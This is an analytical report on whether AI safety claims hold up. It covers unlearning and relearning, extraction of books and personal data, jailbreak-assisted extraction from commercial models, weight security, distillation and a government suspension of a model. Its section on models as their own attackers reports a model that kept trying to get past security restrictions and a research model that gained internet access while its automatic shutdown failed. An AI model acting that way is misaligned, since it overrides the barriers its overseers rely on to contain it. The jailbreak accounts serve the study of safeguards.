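Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer whose model is already trained. Lee and colleagues' 2025 paper proposes a compromise. The developer applies ordinary unlearning, then trains a new model to imitate the unlearned model's answers. The new model learns the behaviour but not the knowledge still hidden in the unlearned model, which makes relearning much harder. This takes far more compute than fine-tuning, because the developer has to repeat much of the training.

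### Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

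Failures doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the new model's improvement over Kimi K3. They would barely hinder an attacker who needs to exploit only one flaw. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker with three flaws to try would have a 99.3% chance of exploiting at least one, compared with 99.9% without the cuts.

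Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. The result fits that aim better than it fits any claim of forgetting, since Moonshot reported that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both of its own scores, which let outsiders see how little the cuts achieved.

The timing of the cuts may explain part of this. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, cutting material from the later training couldn't remove what K3 had already learned. When it announced the model, Moonshot planned to publish the full weights by 4 November, and anyone who has them can try to recover the missing 9.5 points by fine-tuning. The scores alone don't show how much fine-tuning that would take.

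### The cost of relearning

In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much he had retained by how much faster he could learn the same list again. The natural yardstick for a model is similar:

relearning ratio = cost of restoring the ability to the unlearned model ÷ cost of teaching it to a similar model that never had it

The ratio divides the effort needed to bring the unlearned model to a given score by the effort needed to bring a model that never saw the subject to the same score, using the most efficient known method for each. A ratio near zero means that the knowledge was still there, and a ratio of 1 means that the earlier training saves the attacker no effort. Suppose an unlearned model gets back to 60% on a biology test after 2 million tokens of fine-tuning, while a model that never saw the subject needs 400 million.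 The ratio is 0.5%, so it would be misleading to say that the unlearned model had forgotten the subject. For RMU the ratio must be close to zero, since the ten unrelated examples that restore the model's score would teach almost no biology to a model that had never seen it.

The comparison answers Deeb and Roger's complaint that without a baseline, nobody can tell from a relearning time whether the knowledge was hidden or gone. They also warn that some methods simply slow fine-tuning down. A model with such a defence could even have a ratio above 1 without having lost any knowledge, and the ratio would fall sharply if someone found a way round the defence. Any measured ratio is therefore provisional, and developers should try several kinds of attack before reporting a ratio.

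The ratio should also be reported with the cost of the attack. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models have nothing to relearn except whatever the filter missed, so their ratio should be about 1. Yet the computing time for the attack they withstood would cost very little. A safety case for an open-weight model needs to show that an attacker can't afford to teach it the missing knowledge, which is a separate claim from saying that the model has forgotten it.

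The main practical objection is that the baseline is expensive. Few developers would train a second large model without the dangerous data just for comparison. They could instead measure the ratio on smaller models, such as the matching filtered and unfiltered ones that O'Brien and colleagues have released. They could also teach the large model invented material of similar difficulty and record how much training that takes, much as Deeb and Roger did with birthdays. Both methods are approximations, but either would be better than a multiple-choice score alone.

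A developer who has retrained the model without the data, or who has a valid certificate of removal, can reasonably leave out the measurement, because the ratio for that data is then 1, or close to it, by construction. People who want a company to delete their personal data under data-protection law may want that kind of assurance, although they usually care about a particular record rather than a whole subject.

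A closed model whose users can't fine-tune it is a harder case. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removing information that is hard enough to reach. For such users, how easily the model can relearn the information may never matter. But the developer can then claim that the model withholds the information from chat users, and support this with jailbreak tests. Saying that the model has forgotten the information suggests that it would stay lost if someone stole the weights, and only a relearning test or a proof can support that.

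## Claims that training text and personal data cannot be extracted

Researchers say that a model has *memorised* a passage, such as a page of a novel or a stranger's phone number, if its weights encode the passage in some form, and that someone has *extracted* the passage if they get the model to reproduce it. Successful extraction shows that the model had memorised the passage, but a model may also have memorised passages that nobody has managed to extract.

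### Counting the attempts

In the standard test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text. They then check whether it produces exactly the other 50 when it always chooses the most likely next token. The result is yes or no, and repeating the test doesn't change it. But chat services usually choose tokens partly at random, so a user who repeats a prompt may get a different output.

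Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed a measure that includes the number of attempts. A passage is (n, p)-extractable if n samples from the model produce it at least once with probability at least p. If a single sample produces it with probability q, the condition is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

The same formula gives the chance of success after repeated jailbreak attempts, but it fits better here because each sample starts afresh from the same prompt, independent of the others. Researchers who can see the model's probabilities can also calculate q in a single run by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens.

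Suppose the model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a chance of about 83%, so that q, the chance that one query produces the whole passage, is about one in ten thousand. Ten queries then have a 0.1% chance of producing the passage, and ten thousand have a 63% chance. If p, the chance at which the passage counts as exposed, is 50%, the passage is safe from someone with ten queries but not from someone with ten thousand, and the cutoff is 6,932 queries. If the passage contains a phone number and the developer will tolerate only a 1% chance of a leak, the cutoff drops to 101.

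Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't recommend values for n and p, because these should depend on how sensitive the text is. They suggest setting n above the number of queries an attacker could realistically make, and perhaps enforcing this with a limit on requests. The attacker also has to recognise the correct text among ten thousand outputs, which is easy for a card number they can check elsewhere but hard for a page of a novel they don't own.

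In the standard test, a small open model called Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of 10,000 emails from its training data. An attacker who drew enough samples could extract 9.04%. But a user had to query the model more than 17 times per email before 1.3% of the emails had at least an even chance of appearing. The standard test therefore understates the risk from a persistent attacker and overstates the risk from someone who makes only a few queries.

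The 9.04% is an absolute upper limit for this set-up, because the model chose only among the 40 most likely tokens at each step. A passage that required a less likely token could not appear, no matter how many times anyone ran the prompt. But the limit applies only to one prompt per email and this way of choosing tokens.

The result also depends on what counts as a copy. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that one model reproduced exactly with probability 14.3%. Counting two slightly different versions as copies raised the probability to 35.8%. For some other passages, the chance of an exact copy was zero but the chance of a near-copy was over 85%.

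### Books in open-weight models

Many of the same researchers had already tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025). They worked through each book in small steps, giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the chance that it would produce the next 50. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but there were large exceptions. The table shows how much of two books they could extract from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

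| Minimum chance per attempt | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| 10% | 75.4% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 43.3% | 0.12% |

*Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta for copyright infringement. On average, the model had memorised about 0.6% of passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. A developer could truthfully quote that average even if the model had memorised far more of a particular author's work, such as J. K. Rowling's.

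How much text can be extracted also depends on what the attacker already has. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, prompts of 50 tokens made about 12.5% of the book extractable, and prompts of 800 tokens, roughly two pages, raised this to nearly 80%. As a check, the researchers ran the same procedure on books published after the model's training and found only copyright notices and popular quotations.

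This method is impractical for pirating a novel, because the attacker needs half the book to extract the other half. But someone with the weights can use a better search method, which keeps several possible continuations and compares them. Cooper and colleagues used it to generate almost the whole 304-page *Harry Potter* book, starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D" and with some help at the chapter breaks. The generated text scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. They don't consider this result typical of the other books they tested.

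### Books in commercial models

Commercial models have safeguards against copying, and users can't see the models' output probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If it refused, they used an automated jailbreak that tried up to 10,000 variations of the request. If the model continued the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of its text. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly.

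| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* extracted | Cost after the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

These results refute the claim that nobody can extract a book from a model with safeguards. They don't show that books in general are at risk, since most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the models, because they adjusted the settings for each one. For example, GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it produced more when the researchers started again at each chapter and repeated requests it had refused.

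People can also exaggerate how much they have extracted. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that commercial models fine-tuned to expand plot summaries reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that this measurement is invalid. It counted matches of only five words, whereas researchers usually require about 37, and pooled them from 100 attempts at every excerpt. The prompts were detailed summaries of the passages the model was supposed to recall, so the model could have rebuilt some phrases from the summaries.

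Cooper disputes neither the longest passages, one of which ran to about 460 words, nor the claim that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text. The evidence lacks a comparison with the same procedure run on books published after the models were trained, which they can't have memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to decide what counts as extraction.

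Cooper also objects that the study left out its costs, and estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o alone cost over $11,000. That covers 81 books, but the output for each is a set of fragments that a reader could not put in order without the original book. Cooper helped develop the rival way of measuring extraction, but anyone can check these objections against the published method.

### Absolute and relative approaches to personal data

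Data-protection lawyers similarly disagree about whether to take an *absolute* or a *relative* approach to defining personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces the names in its records with codes, keeps the key, and sends the records to a university. Under the absolute approach, the records are still personal data at the university because somebody can link them to patients. Under the relative approach, they are personal data for the hospital, but not for the university if it has no realistic way to identify anyone.

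The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, an organisation has to consider all the means that it or another person is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and available technology. This limits the resources an attacker is assumed to have, but people can disagree about whose knowledge counts under "another person".

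The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) makes the test more concrete by describing a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who starts with no prior knowledge and wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder can search the internet, visit libraries and ask people questions, but the ICO doesn't normally assume that they can hack computers or will commit burglary. This description covers most of a threat model, but it doesn't specify how much time or money the intruder can spend.

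In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, applied the GDPR test to AI models. Its Opinion 28/2024 advised that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting the data directly and the likelihood of a user obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both "insignificant" (EDPB, 2024). Regulators should judge this case by case. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains that they should consider the context in which the developer releases the model, and CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* adds that the assessment should allow for unintended disclosure of the model itself.

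In Hayes and colleagues' notation, the opinion requires a very small p but gives no number, and it makes n depend on what people are likely to do. Including accidental leaks makes the test stricter, because a thousand users who each send the same innocent prompt a few times can together make a leak likely.

The EU Court of Justice addressed the wider dispute in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes replacing the names. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, the Court held that whether such data is personal depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. Mondaq's *It's nothing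 personal* describes this as departing from the earlier assumption that the data is personal whenever any party holds the key to the codes, and as closer to the UK regulator's approach.

But Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that an organisation's duty to tell people which recipients will get their data depends on whether the organisation itself can identify those people when it collects the data. The SRB could identify the authors, so it had this duty even if Deloitte could not identify them.

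In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a relative definition of personal data to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package, citing the Court's case law. In February, the EDPB and the EDPS (2026), which supervises the EU's own institutions, replied that the change went against that case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

The proposal has since met opposition. The Council's presidency sent member states a compromise text of 21 May that deleted the new definition, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). On 1 July, a lawmaker drafting the European Parliament's position also opposed changing the definition, as Tar (2026) reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*. Even without the change, the Court's judgment applies.

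### Ordinary users in copyright cases

In its dispute with The New York Times, OpenAI told the court in February 2024 that the newspaper had obtained copies of its articles only by making tens of thousands of attempts and breaking OpenAI's terms of use. OpenAI added that normal people don't use its products this way. The newspaper replied that it had simply used the product to look for copies of its work. OpenAI thus treats the relevant user as a customer with an ordinary purpose, while the newspaper counts anyone who can get an article out, including its own investigators.

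The main question for the court is whether OpenAI's copying was fair use, a US defence that allows some copying without permission. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling in early November 2026. The US government supports OpenAI's defence.

In November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich decided a case about what more ordinary users could get from a model. GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for musicians, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA argued ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple queries. The court largely upheld GEMA's claims and held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the answers.

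According to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court also ruled that the copy of the lyrics inside the model was itself a reproduction under copyright law. This part of the ruling doesn't depend on how easily a user can extract the lyrics. Extraction is evidence of the copy, so better safeguards against extraction wouldn't remove the infringement. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the judgment isn't final.

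Cooper and colleagues (2025) take a middle position on outputs, on which the case against the developer is stronger if simple prompts can extract the text than if a plaintiff's lawyer has to send hundreds or thousands of prompts. On that view, OpenAI's argument would work fairly well for GPT-4.1, which took 5,179 jailbreak attempts in Ahmed and colleagues' test. It would work less well for a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took none, although asking a model to continue 171 times isn't an ordinary way to read either.

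### What carries over to claims about misuse

A developer who claims that people can't misuse its model could usefully consider the factors the GDPR lists: cost, time, technology and the possibility that the model leaks. The availability of substitutes, which matters in copyright law, is also relevant to misuse. Few people would pay $119.97 for an imperfect copy of *Harry Potter* when a paperback costs much less. Similarly, a model gives an attacker little uplift if they can find the same help more cheaply elsewhere.

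OpenAI's appeal to normal use doesn't apply to safeguards against misuse. If the worry is that readers will stop buying newspapers, it is reasonable to ask how readers usually behave. But hardly any normal user wants to build a weapon, so a safeguard against misuse has to stop the people who prompt abnormally, and they won't mind breaking the terms of use.

Data-protection law also tends to assume that people obey the law. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that a means of identifying someone isn't reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it. But the threat model for a claim about misuse should include people who break the law.

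The harm also differs. The text often identifies the people and owners these laws protect, and they can complain or sue. Someone loses their privacy as soon as a stranger has their private phone number, whereas an answer about a weapon harms nobody until someone acts on it. It may then kill people who had no connection with the model and whom nobody could have identified in advance. Compensation can make up for lost royalties but not for those deaths. A one in a thousand chance of leaking a song lyric might reasonably count as insignificant, but the same chance of helping someone cause a pandemic would not.

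## Claims that a model's weights cannot be stolen or leave

A model's answers can leak a phone number or a chapter of a novel while its weights stay where they are. If the weights themselves get out, the developer can't take them back, and its safeguards no longer protect anything. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), the weights of at least one of the most capable models of its time had already got out by 2024.

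An outsider or an employee may steal a model's weights, or the model may send them out itself. A rival may also copy the model's abilities by asking it questions, without taking the weights. A developer can therefore truthfully say that nobody has stolen its weights while a rival is copying what the model does.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and military takeover. It sorted attackers into five tiers by what they can do and spend, and defined a security level (SL) for each tier.

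| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough limit on their effort | One of its measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as a hobbyist hacker | One person, several days, $1,000 | Logins that require more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort, such as a hacker who tries many companies and moves on | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
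| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation, such as an intelligence agency that runs over 100 a year | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states on one of their few top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

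None of these levels requires a system to stop every attacker. A system at SL3 can "likely" stop the attackers that level covers, and one at SL4 can likely stop most standard state operations. For SL5, RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most top-priority state operations.

RAND doesn't put a number on "likely". Suppose it means that a system stops 95% of operations of a given kind. If intelligence agencies mount ten independent operations against the developer, there is a 40% chance that at least one will succeed.

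The higher levels also require more independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 9% with two layers, 0.8% with four and less than 0.01% with eight. These figures assume that the layers fail independently. If one administrator can switch off all eight, an attacker can get past them all by bribing that administrator.

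The price of an attack is a useful measure for jailbreaks but a less reliable one for weight theft. RAND gives the example of an estimate that buying or developing a way to break into a web browser costs $500,000. A state that already has one can reuse it for much less.

The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that SL5 wasn't yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls for reaching it by 2028 or 2029, starting with buildings, hardware and staff because they take years to plan. So a developer who claims in 2026 that no government could steal its weights is claiming more security than is expected before 2028 on the standard's timeline.

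Most developers aim lower. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 recommended security roughly in line with SL2 for models at its weapons threshold, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The security goal in the EU's code of practice, which must cover at least insiders and non-state outsiders, is closest to SL3. GovAI reports that Anthropic has committed to keeping at least the protections of its own standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes measures such as isolating risky work from the internet, but doesn't specify which tier of attacker they should stop.

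### Anthropic's insiders

ASL-3 and SL3 have similar names, but the two standards treat employees differently. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that models under ASL-3 would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods.

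On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed this promise by amending a footnote. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state.

An employee counted as a "sophisticated" insider if they had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights, whatever their skill. An expert hacker in the accounts department who could not request that access was therefore a "basic" insider.

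Critics accused Anthropic of quietly weakening the standard at the last minute so that the company could meet it. They also pointed out that outsiders didn't know how many employees had this access or which systems counted. The exclusion might be tolerable if 20 employees out of 1,000 could reach the weights, but if 500 could, the promise to protect the weights from employees would exclude half the staff.

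Anthropic held that the change was small and public, and called it "a minor revision" in its log of policy versions. It repeated in a footnote to the 22 May announcement that sophisticated insiders were out of scope, according to extracts published by AI for Less Suffering. The company responded similarly to a related complaint that it had dropped a promise to define its next level, ASL-4, before reaching ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy containing that promise "outdated" and pointed to the past versions on Anthropic's website.

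Anthropic was right to publish the exclusion. If it couldn't yet stop an engineer with access to the weights, saying so was better than promising it could. But the change mattered, because the excluded employees are the ones who would find it easiest to steal the weights, and the experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. The timing was also bad, because a company that changes a standard days before applying it gives outsiders little reason to believe the standard constrains it.

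Later versions of the policy only partly settled whether it requires protection against sophisticated insiders. Version 3.0 keeps the ASL-3 protections as a minimum, but the ASL-3 standard left out sophisticated insiders, so that minimum alone is not a commitment to stop them. Version 3.4 addresses malicious employees only in its recommendations for AI that automates the work of top researchers.

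### Limits on outgoing data

The weights of a leading model are so large that sending them anywhere takes time. A developer can exploit this by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold them, and Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind when it activated ASL-3. The calculation is simple:

time to send the weights = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

One terabyte is 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At 10 megabits (10⁷ bits) a second, sending it takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

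| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte | Time if the thief shrinks the weights to a quarter of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |

The last column allows for the fact that anyone can store weights less precisely, usually with some loss of quality.

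With such a limit, the developer no longer has to claim that the weights cannot leave. It can claim that they cannot leave before someone notices and stops them, which is true if

time to send the weights > time to notice + time to stop the transfer

This claim is much easier to defend, partly because a thief whom the developer interrupts halfway gains little. Half of a model's weights won't normally run as a model.

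The claim still assumes that the weights can leave only through the slow connection. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, and there may be another copy of the weights on a less secure system. The claim also assumes that the thief cannot raise the limit. RAND's SL4 puts the limit in hardware because a skilled attacker may have taken control of the software.

A thief who can stay unnoticed for a year is harder to stop, because taking a terabyte in that time requires an average of only about 250,000 bits a second, or 2.5% of a 10-megabit connection. RAND warns that most of the advanced, persistent intruders that security teams worry about go undiscovered for years. A slow connection helps against them only if the developer also looks for small, steady flows of data that shouldn't be there.

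Output limits also restrict the model's ordinary answers, which may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about them. Some thought the limits extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very costly. A popular service that wrote 500 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, would send out two terabytes of text a day, or about 185 megabits a second. A total limit of 10 megabits a second would shut down most of that service. If a thief could hide stolen data in 1% of the unrestricted traffic, a terabyte would take 50 days to leave. Output limits are much easier to apply to a research system that nobody outside the company uses.

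Defenses that rely on the large size of a model's weights don't protect secrets that take up little space. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five-level scheme to research know-how, such as a better way to train models, and notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can give some of it away.

### The model as its own attacker

The attackers discussed so far have been people. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on an earlier rewrite of the policy, notes that the policy before that rewrite also aimed to contain a model that might send out its own weights, whereas the rewritten policy dealt only with security against theft.

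A developer can plan for thieves by studying what earlier thieves have done, but when the potential attacker is a model still in training, the developer doesn't yet know how skilled it will be. The barriers have to hold while the developer finds out. Models also become more skilled with each generation, so an unchanged barrier that was strong enough for last year's model may be too weak for this year's.

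A model with no goal of escaping may still try to get past a security restriction because the restriction blocks its task. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop when they reached such a restriction and return to the user, but that a newer model, which can work on a task for much longer, often kept trying.

Persistence matters because training involves many attempts. Suppose a model works through 100,000 tasks during a training run, with a one in a million chance of getting past a barrier on each. The chance that it gets out at least once is about 10%. If the next model is ten times as likely to get past the barrier on each task, the chance rises to 63%.

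A model is also hard to place in one of RAND's tiers. In August 2026 OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra might meet its Critical threshold for hacking, and it didn't announce until September that the model had reached it. Such a model may match some of RAND's stronger attackers at hacking. But a model can't carry a hard drive out of the building, and unlike a foreign hacker, it starts inside the system. A developer that has reached SL3 against human attackers therefore can't assume the same measures would contain its own model.

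A claim of containment can quickly become out of date, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face that summer, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and rebuilt parts of its research environment. It designed the new controls so that no single failure would give a model access to the internet. If monitoring raised a top-priority alarm, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

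Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades had proved insufficient. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access despite them. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

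Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the incident: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The model could in fact access the internet, and monitoring detected this, but detection didn't stop the run.

The model had gained internet access, which isn't the same as removing its weights, but the delay shows why the calculation should include the time needed to stop a transfer. In two and a half hours, a connection of 10 megabits per second could carry about 11 gigabytes, or 1% of a terabyte, while one of 1 gigabit per second could carry the whole terabyte.

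OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and had itself attacked the system again. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the company announced on 23 October that it had resumed this work with tighter security and barred internet access during frontier training. The September run wasn't supposed to have live internet access either, so the ban alone is little reassurance.

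The testing and the faster shutdown matter more. In November OpenAI said that its strongest models now test the containment continually, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection could carry only about 4 gigabytes in that time. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and in September the run continued long after the alarm.

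Using models to test containment is sensible because their skill grows along with the skill of the models they test. But a developer can only test with the models it already has, and the one in training may be better at hacking. OpenAI can reasonably claim that its current models failed to escape under the conditions it tested. To make the same claim about its next model, it needs either a large safety margin or a way to check the model's hacking skill repeatedly during training and stop training if that skill rises too fast.

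### Copying a model through ordinary access

A rival can copy a model's abilities without getting past any of these barriers. RAND includes this kind of copying among its 38 routes because a developer can protect the weights perfectly and still lose much of what makes them valuable.

In a few cases, outsiders have worked out some of a model's weights from its answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in queries. This layer turns the model's internal signals into a score for every possible next token. The scores follow a pattern that reveals the layer's size and, up to a change of coordinates, its contents. The researchers estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used commercial model, would cost less than $2,000.

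OpenAI and Google changed their services in response, so those prices no longer apply. One layer is also far too little to run a model. But the result refuted, at little cost, the claim that ordinary customers couldn't learn any of a commercial model's weights.

*Distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers, is a bigger commercial threat. A rival can use it to build a model with different weights but similar abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

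These are accusations by competitors, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the three companies' models gained. Distillation also works best for a company that already has a capable model and the computing power to train it further, so a rival with neither would gain little from 16 million answers.

The copying could have been cheap. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long and cost $15 per million tokens, all 16 million answers would have cost about $240,000. They would have taken up roughly 64 gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of a large model's weights. A limit on outgoing data wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic was selling the answers.

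RAND's SL3 measures include a cap on requests from the same credentials, but this might not have helped much either. The 16 million exchanges were spread across 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. The developer has to recognise that thousands of accounts belong to the same customer, who has an incentive to hide it. Anyone who claims that rivals can't copy a model should therefore specify how many accounts the rivals can open and how much of the model's performance they would have to reproduce.

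## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, after learning of a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. The public lost access for 18 days while officials and Anthropic disagreed about how well the model's safeguards had to work.

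### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 was available to the public. When its classifiers flagged a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. According to Anthropic's launch figures, reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions, and more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

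In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic put the total testing time at thousands of hours, including work by the US government and AISI. Testers had found no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower ones, that universal ones would probably be found eventually, and that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer at present. The record of broken safeguards supports this last claim, though no theorem proves it for a real product.

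Anthropic had therefore made an attacker-relative claim. The company aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and catch successful attacks quickly through monitoring.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable after the release, found a way past some of its safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June in a call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard the same day that Jassy was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

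There are conflicting accounts of what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without explaining it.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to both models.

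### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic showed the researchers' report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

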